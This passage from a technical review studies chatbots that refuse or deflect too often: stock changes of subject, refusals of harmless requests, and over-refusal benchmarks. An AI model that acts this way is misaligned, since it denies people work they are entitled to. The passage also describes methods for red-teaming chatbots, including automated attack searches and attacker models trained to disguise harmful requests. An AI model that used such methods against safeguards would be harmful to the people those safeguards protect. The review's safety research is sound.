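| 1.0 | 83.4 | 0.4 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | – | – | 66.1 | 0.9 |

Xu and colleagues chose a weight of 0.3 for the fixed apology and 1.5 for the change of subject. Their deletion filter, which used a very similar rule, had flagged only about 30 percent of Reddit examples. If the test messages were typical, more than half of the changes of subject at a weight of 1.5 were replies to exchanges that the classifier would not have flagged.

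A simplified calculation shows how the weight can cause this. Suppose a share q of the training examples similar to a message have a stock reply, and training draws each of these w times as often as an unchanged example. The chatbot that fits the data best gives the stock reply a probability of

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If q is 0.1, the probability is 0.1 when w is 1 and 0.25 when w is 3.

Beam search can make a fixed sentence with a probability of 0.1 almost certain to be chosen, because the remaining 0.9 is divided among a huge number of possible replies. A 15-word reply with a probability of one in five for each word has a total probability of about one in 30 billion. This would also explain why the fixed apology appeared more often than the change of subject at every weight, since the change of subject divides its probability among 1,087 topics. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.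 If it is right, sampling from the same weights would produce fewer needless deflections but let more offensive replies through.

In friendly conversation, the baked-in versions changed the subject in at most 0.5 percent of replies, compared with 2.6 percent for the filter that used the first classifier. A filter for sensitive topics such as religion and politics changed the subject in 8 percent of replies, and people preferred the undefended chatbot to it by 63 to 37 percent. The two filters combined also changed the subject in 8 percent of replies, yet people liked that version as much as the undefended chatbot. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

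Repeated rounds of repair could make needless deflection worse, because false alarms make up a growing share of the replies that the program replaces.

### Repairing DialoGPT with machine-written attacks

Zhang and colleagues, who used a reverse model to build BAD+ from the human-written BAD messages, substituted safe replies for unsafe ones on inputs from an automated search. They fine-tuned a DialoGPT with 355 million weights on messages that often drew unsafe replies, pairing each with a reply that changed the subject to one of 746 topics. To protect ordinary conversation, they mixed in single exchanges from Blended Skill Talk, a collection of friendly dialogues, in a 4:1 ratio, but they don't say which of the two sets was larger.

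They compared training messages from BAD and BAD+ at the same budget, dividing the messages among the 12 subjects as evenly as possible. They tested the repaired chatbot as they had tested the attacks, with ten sampled replies per message and the same two classifiers.

With 1,200 or 12,000 messages, BAD+ reduced unsafe replies more than BAD did. BAD was too small for larger budgets, but using 120,000 messages from BAD+ reduced unsafe replies further. The advantage of BAD+ was clearly larger for the five subjects with the fewest examples in BAD: profanity, drugs, religion, medical matters and sexual content.

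Much of that advantage probably came from better coverage of the subjects. An even split of 12,000 messages needs 1,000 on each subject, and BAD had fewer than 145 successful medical messages. The result doesn't show that a machine-written attack is more useful for training than a human-written one on the same subject. About 12 percent of BAD+ also consists of the successful BAD messages.

A second experiment held the number of messages fixed and varied how often they drew unsafe replies. One training set had 1,200 messages that drew them at least half the time, and the other had 1,200 that did so less often. Each set also included 11,000 ordinary exchanges. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies.

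| Training messages | Strong test attacks | Weak test attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 69.9 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| Weak attacks | 28.2 | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| Strong attacks | 21.3 | 13.5 | 17.4 |

Training on strong attacks protected better against other strong attacks than training on weak ones did, and about equally well against weak attacks. This supports using a search to find training messages, since a search can discard attempts that seldom work. But training on weak attacks still cut the unsafe rate by more than half, so most of the benefit came from learning to change the subject, regardless of how strong the training attacks were.

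Some of the remaining 17.4 percent may be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 message-reply pairs by hand and found that the classifiers had judged 86 correctly. More importantly, they report no test of how often the repaired chatbot changed the subject in ordinary conversation, even though a chatbot that deflected every message would have scored extremely well on their measure.

### What the safe reply should say

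Changing the subject is easy to implement because one template works for every message, and some evidence suggests it calms abusive users. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a chatbot that tried several replies to offensive remarks from real users. Politely avoiding the remark, using the person's name and suggesting a new topic worked better than empathy or confrontation at preventing another offensive remark. Using the name backfired when the chatbot asked why the person had made the remark. However, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* warns that a reply can do well on this kind of measure and still be inadequate in other ways. A random new topic would be a terrible answer to someone who mentions harming themselves, a case that Xu and colleagues left out of their study.

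Replies that fit the context can avoid this problem. *ProsocialDialog* (2022) is a collection of dialogues whose replies give constructive feedback based on social rules of thumb. It separates situations that need human intervention, such as emergencies, from those that need a careful answer. Canary, a model trained on it, supplies a relevant rule when a conversation becomes problematic. In human evaluations, adding Canary made large language models' replies better overall and better at encouraging considerate behavior.

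The ratings that Cercas Curry and Rieser collected also support varying the reply. Crowdworkers scored responses to harassment from 0 to 1 by how acceptable they would be at work. Polite refusals scored highest overall, at 0.480, followed by deliberate changes of subject at 0.414, flirting at 0.344 and insulting the user back at 0.341. But after sexual demands, evasive answers scored highest, at 0.483, though they scored only 0.376 after questions about gender and sexuality. Crowdworkers aged 45 and over gave jokes 0.308, while those aged 25 to 34 gave them 0.445. These averages are a rough guide, because the crowdworkers were judging someone else's conversation and their scores varied widely.

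People accept a refusal more easily when it gives a reason, and they react better still to a partial answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people prewritten answers to questions that could be harmless or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes, and asked each person to imagine having a particular motive. A flat refusal got the worst reactions. A refusal with a reason did somewhat better, as did an offer of related information. A partial answer, which gives general information without usable details, had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on how helpful and satisfying people found the reply.

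People's preferences don't show which reply is safe, because participants given a malicious motive also liked full answers best. The partial answers were deliberately vague and never said that anything was missing, which could mislead someone with a legitimate question. All the participants were in the United States and saw only single exchanges.

Zheng and colleagues also scored the same kinds of reply with six reward models, which supply the training signal in reinforcement learning. The models often ranked partial answers last, and several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was malicious. A developer who used such a model to choose the replacement replies would tend to get flat refusals, the kind users dislike most.

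### Training on safe completions

OpenAI changed its training in this direction for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The older model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but flatly refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

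The new training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe reply has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Suppose a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. They earn 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the second. Under a reward that only checked whether the model had refused, both would earn the same.

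Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned to give safe completions or to refuse. Outside reviewers compared how the two versions replied to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30 percent. The share of replies with the lowest safety rating was a third smaller for the safe-completion model.

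Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts, some of them about hate speech, gave similar results, except that the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues say these extra failures were probably less severe. In the same grading, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models.

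*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, aiming to make a model's refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses.

### Measuring over-refusal

The standard tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts that included 5,914 harmless ones from public collections, and found the older over-refusal tests close to saturated, meaning that models get nearly perfect scores. A good score by one of the newest models is therefore weak evidence that it will answer other harmless requests.

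The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) counts refusals on 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except in three categories where refusing is correct. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, GPT-4o 17.67 and GPT-5 11.34. Some of the refused requests may have deserved refusal, so a low score isn't proof of over-refusal. GPT-5's low score doesn't contradict the results from Yuan and colleagues, because the scoring ignores whether a refusal includes an explanation or a useful alternative.

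Automatic judges can also mistake safe replies for unsafe ones. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a classifier sorted replies into refusing, hedging and engaging. It labelled some replies as engaging even though they sent the user to support services and gave no help with the harmful request, which made safe models look less safe.

A graded scale avoids some of these problems. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five levels, where level 1 is a direct answer and level 2 includes refusals that offer a useful safe alternative. At level 5, the model refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. For harmless prompts, the paper's training reward averages a helpfulness score and a judge's verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. The judge checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A sudden suggestion to talk about paddleboarding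 contains no such phrase, so developers who repair a chatbot with changes of subject would have to count its off-topic replies to harmless messages separately.

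## Penalties and safe replies compared

Penalizing an offensive reply directly makes it less likely but doesn't specify what the chatbot should write instead. Training on a safe substitute does specify this, though it makes the offensive reply less likely only indirectly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that have to learn how "not" changes an answer. The training data covers only a few of the countless ways a chatbot can insult people, so the choice of method depends largely on how each one affects replies outside that data.

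### What happens to an unmentioned reply

In the earlier example, a chatbot has written "you are" and chooses among four words. Suppose again that training can change each logit independently, and let p_j be the probability of word j. A step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of "stupid" raises the logit of every other word j by p_j. A step of the same size that raises the log-probability of "kind" lowers the logit of every other word j by p_j. If training takes both steps at once, these changes cancel for every word except "stupid" and "kind".

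| Next word | Before | Penalty on "stupid" | "Kind" as safe reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| dumb | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| kind | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| late | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The chance of an insult falls from 0.70 to about 0.64 with the penalty, 0.48 with the safe reply and 0.41 with both. Neither example includes "dumb" or "late", but the penalty makes both words more likely and the safe reply makes them less likely. The probability of "dumb" changes more in each case. With the penalty and the safe reply together, "dumb" is still three times as likely as "late".

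In a real network, similar words move together because the logit of word j is w_j · h, the product of the word's vector and the model's internal summary of the text. Let w_b be the vector of the bad word, w_s that of the safe word, and m the average of all the word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If a step changes only h, the logit of word j changes in proportion to

- w_j · (m − w_b) with the penalty
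- w_j · (w_s − m) with the safe reply
- w_j · (w_s − w_b) with both

Razin and colleagues derive the third expression for preference training on one-word replies, apart from a term that is the same for every unmentioned word. Penalizing a bad word mainly suppresses words with similar vectors, so an unrelated insult may become more likely. Training on a safe reply suppresses any likely reply that does not resemble it. This works better against unforeseen insults, but it also suppresses harmless replies, which is one way a chatbot can learn to deflect too much.

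### Letting the model choose the alternative

Developers often have bad replies but no safe ones to pair with them. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, let the model supply the alternative, one token at a time. At each position in the bad reply, the program takes the model's k most likely tokens, leaving out the bad one, and draws one of them at random according to their probabilities. If s₋ is the logit of the bad token and s₊ the logit of the drawn one, the loss is

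L = log(1 + e^(s₋ − s₊))

The loss has a slope of p₋ / (p₋ + p₊) with respect to the bad token's logit and the opposite slope for the drawn token's, where p₋ and p₊ are the two tokens' probabilities. Training therefore lowers the bad token's logit and raises the drawn token's by the same amount. The slope approaches zero as the bad token becomes much rarer than the drawn one, so this loss needs no stopping rule. It is still weak against rare words. If the bad token has a probability of 1/59 and the drawn token 0.3, the slope is about 0.05, roughly three times that of unlikelihood but far below that of the log p penalty.

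The drawn token may also be offensive. In the example, the program would draw "dumb" half the time. One step of size 1 would then make "stupid" less likely but raise the total chance of an insult from 0.70 to 0.72. If the program drew "kind" instead, the same step would lower the total to 0.51. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model being good enough to offer reasonable alternatives. They also train it on good replies with the ordinary loss, which should make such alternatives more likely.

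An iterative version can correct some of the bad draws. After the first round of training, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged collection. If the first round made "dumb" more likely, the model will probably write it, and the classifier can label that reply bad. The prompts stay the same, so this process finds new bad replies but no new prompts that trigger them.

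Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on a BlenderBot with 400 million weights. The training data combined labeled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (WikiToxic), the messages from Dinan and colleagues' attack rounds, and BAD. To measure safety, they gave the model toxic comments from WikiToxic and calculated the share of its replies that a classifier labeled safe. To measure ordinary conversation, they calculated the word overlap (F1) between the model's replies and human replies in ConvAI2, a collection of everyday dialogues. The last column shows the results of the same safety test with Perspective API.

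| Method | ConvAI2 F1 | Safe replies (%) | Safe replies, Perspective API (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 15.9 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| FUDGE | 15.4 | 62.8 | – |
| PACER | 15.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Reranker | 15.3 | 74.6 | – |
| Unlikelihood | 16.5 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| Sigmoid | 16.5 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| Director | 16.4 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 16.5 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| CRINGE, iterative | 16.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

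The reranker uses a separate classifier to choose among finished replies, while FUDGE and PACER use one at every token. Director builds the classifier into the chatbot. The sigmoid method replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each token.

One round of CRINGE gave more safe replies than unlikelihood with no loss in F1, but it did no better than Director or the sigmoid method. There is more reason for caution about the iterative version's 99.9 percent, because the same classifier labeled the replies for its second round and scored the test. Perspective API gave the same figure, which is some reassurance, but it scored Director slightly higher and showed only half the gap between unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE.

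More rounds may also make the model worse at general conversation. In a separate test of this with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the iterative version had a lower F1 than the one-round version (17.8 compared with 18.4) on topics absent from the training data.

All the methods in this comparison also trained the chatbot on good replies, so the results rank the penalties but do not test a penalty alone against substitution.

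### Fixed and varied safe messages

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) make a more direct comparison in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Meta had opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in the United States in August 2022, and they used people's conversations with it to train its successor, BlenderBot 3x. They compared methods on a version with 3 billion weights.

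They first trained a reward model to predict whether people would rate a reply good or bad, then used its labels to train the chatbot with the CRINGE loss. A safety classifier picked out unsafe replies from the public conversations, and the researchers tried five ways of using them:

- **Penalty only:** apply the CRINGE loss to the unsafe reply.
- **Fixed message:** replace every unsafe reply with the same sentence, which calls the subject sensitive and suggests another.
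- **Varied messages:** take a name or thing from the user's last message and insert it into one of several templates.
- **Varied messages in both directions:** also apply the CRINGE loss to these messages when they follow harmless conversation.
- **Varied messages in both directions, plus penalty:** add the penalty on unsafe replies.

The safety columns show the percentage of replies that the classifier labeled safe, from level 0 (conversations with no flagged messages) to level 3 (the most adversarial conversations). F1 measures overlap with replies that experts preferred.

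| Version | Reward model: good (%) | F1 | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 16.52 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 64.2 |
| Trained with reward model | 90.4 | 17.48 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 79.6 | 59.8 |
| Penalty only | 71.3 | 12.27 | 98.0 | 90.4 | 79.4 | 64.8 |
| Fixed message | 39.7 | 13.82 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Varied messages | 87.7 | 15.59 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
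| Varied, both directions | 90.4 | 17.18 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Varied, both directions, plus penalty | 88.8 | 17.35 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The penalty alone hardly improved safety and made conversation much worse. Xu and colleagues found that the chatbot often became incoherent, perhaps because it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. Adolphs and colleagues got a better result with the same penalty, which may be partly because their training data included safe replies.

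The fixed message made the chatbot safe but overcautious. Xu and colleagues suggest that the message appeared too often as a target and had too little connection to the messages before it, so the chatbot learned to use it as a general reply. Varied deflections, each tied to a subject, restored most of the lost quality. The chatbot still overused them because it had learned when to deflect but had seen no examples marking a deflection as wrong. Training on ordinary replies lowers the probability of a deflection after a harmless message, but only in proportion to how likely it already is. The CRINGE loss penalizes unwanted deflections directly, and it restored most of the quality still missing.

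Xu and colleagues inferred the overuse of deflections from the lower reward scores and F1, but did not report how often the chatbot deflected. The reward scores are not independent evidence, because the same reward model labeled the earlier training data. The safety classifier also chose the unsafe replies for training and scored the results. It would naturally rate a stock deflection as safe, and all four substitution versions scored above 99 percent, so the safety scores cannot be used to rank them. F1 depends on neither model, and it supports the main finding that negative examples in harmless conversations reduced the damage.

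People rated the full BlenderBot 3x, which has 175 billion weights, but only after harmless conversations. They judged 94.4 percent of its replies good and 0.4 percent inappropriate, compared with 85.3 percent and 1.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. The reported training of BlenderBot 3x consisted of three rounds of CRINGE, so these ratings do not test the safe messages.

### Learning from a safe model and a toxic model

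A single bad reply tells the chatbot about one token at each position. Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, wanted a signal for the whole vocabulary. They fine-tuned one extra model on safe text and another on toxic text. Their method, LOT, uses the probabilities from both models to train the chatbot with the loss

L = ξ L_MLE + λ JS(P, P_safe) − γ JS(P, P_toxic)

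L_MLE is the ordinary training loss, and ξ, λ and γ are weights. P is the chatbot's next-token distribution, and the other two distributions come from the extra models. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging their KL divergences from their midpoint. It cannot exceed 1 when the logarithms have base 2, so the term that pushes the chatbot away from the toxic model is bounded, unlike the log p penalty. If the toxic model often generates "dumb" and the safe model rarely does, the loss penalizes "dumb" even when the training reply contains "stupid" but not "dumb".

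Khalatbari and colleagues trained BlenderBot-small, a chatbot with about 90 million weights, on BAD. They measured toxicity with a classifier from ParlAI, a toolkit for dialogue research. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.13 | 14.8 |
| Ordinary training on all of BAD | 2.83 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary training on BAD's safe examples | 1.16 | 8.0 |
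| LOT, toward the safe model only | 1.23 | 7.0 |
| LOT, away from the toxic model only | 1.27 | 7.7 |
| LOT, both | 0.61 | 7.3 |

Each signal alone did slightly worse than ordinary training on the safe examples, but using both roughly halved toxicity. Humans had labeled the training examples, so the ParlAI classifier that scored the replies had not been used to select the training data. Human raters also judged LOT's replies safer than those of the chatbot trained on all of BAD, by more than three to one.

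The experiment covered only single messages and replies, so it did not test whether the repaired chatbot would stay polite as a conversation deteriorated. The method also requires two extra models during training, which need more computing resources as the chatbot gets larger. The chatbot tested was small and, unlike most current chatbots, had not already learned to refuse harmful requests.

### Penalizing replies with similar meanings

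The semantic-distance loss from Lu and colleagues, which compares token embeddings, needs no toxic model. For each token u in an unsafe reply, the loss is

L = −|e_u − Σ_w P(w) e_w|²

where e_w is the embedding of token w, scaled to length 1. Suppose the cosine between "stupid" and "dumb" is 0.9 and the cosine between "stupid" and "kind" is 0.1. Moving all the probability to "dumb" gives a loss of −0.2, while moving it to "kind" gives −1.8. A −log(1 − p) penalty would be zero in both cases. The loss approximates the earth mover's distance, the cost of turning one distribution into another when moving probability between dissimilar tokens costs more.

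Lu and colleagues compared both penalties with Safety-Tuned Llamas, an earlier method that trains on safe replies. In this comparison, GPT-3.5 wrote those replies. Each model also learned from 20,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the total number of harmful replies to the 518 toxic prompts from four test sets.

| Model and number of safety examples | Safe replies | −log(1 − p) penalty | Semantic-distance penalty |
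|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 7B, 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 7B, 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 7B, 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B, 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 13B, 500 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 13B, 300 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 13B, 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |

Penalties outperformed safe replies here, the reverse of the BlenderBot result. With 100 examples, most of the difference came from I-CoNa, a test set covering hateful speech. Training on the 20,000 instructions had also taught the models how to answer, which may be why the penalty did not make them incoherent. A language-model judge preferred Llama 7B's answers to a reference model's 57.4 percent of the time after training with the semantic method, compared with 56.1 percent after training on instructions alone.

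The comparison favors the penalties because OpenAI's moderation service both selected the unsafe replies used in the penalty training and gave the yes-or-no verdicts on the results. The automatic score mentioned earlier, which showed nearly safe replies under both penalties, came from a second classifier that was not used in the selection.

Models trained with penalties still refused harmless prompts, even though their training data contained no refusals. Lu and colleagues tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. As training made a model safer, it refused more harmless prompts, and this tradeoff was the same for all three methods. Adding 3,335 harmless prompts that looked harmful, each with an answer, to the training data did not help. The penalties became less effective, and strengthening them made the model answer some prompts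 in languages other than English.

### A safe and an unsafe reply to the same message

DPO combines the two signals when each pair contains a safe and an offensive reply to the same message. This is the "Both" column in the calculation at the start of this section.

That calculation holds only where the two replies diverge. Suppose the safe reply is "you are kind" and the bad one is "you are stupid and lazy". After "you are", training can make "stupid" less likely and "kind" more likely. After "you are stupid and", only the bad reply provides a training signal, so DPO just penalizes "lazy", and the lost probability can go to any other word. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that a model's confidence in most replies fell much faster under DPO than under ordinary training at the same learning rate. Razin and colleagues had found that both replies became less likely, and *Gradient-Gated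 DPO* (2026) reports the same result in a small model trained on human preferences.

Razin and colleagues reduced this problem by removing pairs of similar replies. Their similarity score is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

where H₊ is the sum of the model's internal summaries while it processes the preferred reply, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. Higher scores predicted larger falls in the preferred reply's probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful replies each lowered refusal rates when used alone, while pairs built from human-labeled replies by a range of models did not.

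Using two models is one way to get clearly different replies. *QA-LIGN* (2025) builds its comparison model from pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplies the preferred reply and an uncensored version supplies the rejected one. Ordinary preference data can rank an unsafe reply above a safe one. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which reverses such pairs before training.

The safe reply should be one the model is likely to write itself. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when instructed to refuse. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on its own refusals did not have these effects. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes overfitting in safety training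 to models learning unequally from the preferred and rejected replies in each pair, and adjusts the strength of the two training signals to compensate.

### Comparisons on recent models

Several studies from 2026 test these methods on open models, often in languages with little safety data. Their safe replies are mostly refusals of harmful requests rather than polite answers to abuse, but the models seem to overuse them in a similar way. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models only on refusals. Three of them refused more than 80 percent of harmless requests by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth. Mixing in helpful answers produced versions that refused about 90 to 93 percent of harmful requests and 14 to 23 percent of harmless ones. The best mixture differed by model.

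Adding preference training after safe-reply training seems to mainly reduce over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used DPO for this second step on Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in many languages, and checked a sample of 5,000 replies with independent judges. Safe-reply training lowered the attack success rate by 3 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, the test and the judge. DPO then lowered it by at most another 4 points on Apertus and did not reliably lower it on Llama, where one judge found a rise of 7 points. DPO cut over-refusal by 4 to 11 points in every comparison that measured it. All the preference pairs came from Apertus, which may explain why DPO improved Llama's safety less.

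*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found a similar division in Hausa. A model trained on the study's best safe examples wrongly refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests. DPO reduced this to 11 percent, and the model still refused every harmful request. But the wording of its replies got worse, which refusal rates alone would not show. Before DPO, 32 percent of the replies to harmful requests were of medium or high quality. Afterward, 94 to 95 percent of refusals were of low quality.

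Preference training can also fail to change behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with a billion weights that tended to comply with harmful requests. None stopped it from complying, although training could reach nearly perfect accuracy at ranking the safe reply above the harmful one. The paper attributes this to a strong existing tendency to comply and too few training pairs, and recommends checking the replies the model actually writes.

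## Training the attacker and the chatbot against each other

Training with penalties, safe replies or preference pairs corrects failures that a search found in one version of the chatbot. After this training, many of the old attacks no longer work, but inputs that used to be harmless may now lead to bad replies.

Suppose a chatbot replies offensively to 40 percent of questions about being invisible and to 10 percent of questions about its most embarrassing moment. An attacker model trained against it will ask mostly about being invisible. A round of training to fix those replies cuts the first rate to 5 percent and leaves the second at 10. When replayed, the old attacks now succeed 5 percent of the time, but an attacker that switches to embarrassing moments succeeds twice as often. If the next round covers only embarrassing moments, the rate for invisibility may rise again.

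### The loop as a game

A lasting repair has to work against the best attack on the repaired chatbot. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a game between an attacker A, which writes a message x, and a defender D, the chatbot, which writes a reply y. Training looks for

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

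where r is a reward between −1 and 1 and E is the average over messages and replies. An unsafe reply earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe and useful reply earns more. The game is zero-sum, because whatever the defender gains the attacker loses.

In each round, the attacker adapts its messages to the current chatbot, and the chatbot then adapts its replies to the new messages. Developers can train the two models in turn, or train both at the same time, which is called self-play.

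A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium the chatbot replies safely to every message. If some message drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the chatbot to an average of −1. The chatbot could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

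The proof does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. A reply counts as safe if the reward model scores it as safe. The proof also assumes that the chatbot always gives the same reply to a given message. For a chatbot that samples its replies, the same argument shows only that the average reward for each message is at least 0. A chatbot that gave a perfect reply nine times out of ten and an insult the tenth time would average 0.8.

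### Alternating rounds

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the two models take turns. Both started as copies of LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary instructions. The researchers also collected about 2,400 provocative prompts, used about 1,700 for training and kept the rest for testing. The attacker learned to read one prompt and write another on the same subject in the same style. Each round then had four steps:

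1. The attacker writes variations on the prompts that succeeded in the previous round.
2. The chatbot answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, learning to produce each one from the earlier prompt that led to it.
4. The chatbot trains on those of its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

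This is safe-response substitution with replies that the chatbot wrote itself. But a prompt that drew only an unsafe answer gives the chatbot no good answer to learn from, so it trains only the attacker. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in the first round by generating extra answers with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, and in the last round by sampling several answers to each prompt.

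The table gives the violation rate, the percentage of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original collection | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness test set | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

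In the second round, violations on both fixed sets fell by about a third, but the attacker's new prompts succeeded slightly more often than before. A developer who looked only at the fixed sets would have missed the increase. By the fourth round, only a tenth of the attacker's prompts succeeded, and Ge and colleagues stopped because they could no longer collect enough training material. They suggested adding human testers or other attack methods to continue.

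Human raters found a smaller improvement than the reward model did. On the prompts held back from the original collection, they found violations in 17.2 percent of answers before training and 8.0 percent after it, a fall of about 54 percent, compared with about 85 percent by the reward model's scores. The reward model had also chosen the chatbot's training answers, which may have inflated its scores for the trained chatbot. However, this cannot fully explain the gap, because the reward model also found fewer violations than people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

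Helpfulness scores on one set of ordinary questions were 3 to 4 percent lower after the fourth round than after the first, and scores on a second, public set barely changed. Neither set focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, so these scores are a weak measure of over-refusal.

Retraining the attacker made a difference. When Ge and colleagues prompted an attacker with examples but never retrained it, it succeeded least often, and training on its prompts improved the chatbot very little. Optimized suffixes drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect after one round of fine-tuning.

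### Training both at the same time

Liu and colleagues update both players at every training step. A single model plays both roles, following different instructions for each:

1. The program draws seed prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic requests. Half are harmful and half are harmless.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites half of the seeds. It disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look dangerous. The other seeds stay as they are.
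3. The model, as defender, replies to all the messages.
4. A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights using the rewards for both roles.

In each role, the model first writes some private reasoning, which it does not see when it plays the other role.

The harmless seeds keep the chatbot from winning by refusing everything, which it could do if every message were harmful. The chatbot therefore gains or loses one amount depending on whether its reply is harmful, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse. If both amounts are 1, the chatbot gets the following rewards, and the attacker gets the opposite.

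| Message | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, a chatbot that always refused would average 1, and one that made no mistakes would average 2. But a safe and constructive answer to a harmful request earns 0 unless the judge counts it as a refusal, so the rewards encourage the flat refusals that OpenAI designed its safe-completion training to replace.

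Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama whose tendency to refuse had been almost eliminated beforehand. The table gives percentages before and after self-play. The first two columns show the share of disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful reply, and the last shows the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the models answered.

| Model | WildGuardTest attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless requests answered |
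|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.5 / 24.5 | 86.6 / 53.9 | 99.2 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.3 / 17.9 | 86.4 / 48.9 | 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.9 / 8.0 | 74.2 / 37.2 | 99.2 / 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 / 9.4 | 67.5 / 21.4 | 98.4 / 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few refusals | 47.8 / 13.8 | 99.1 / 24.0 | 99.2 / 80.6 |

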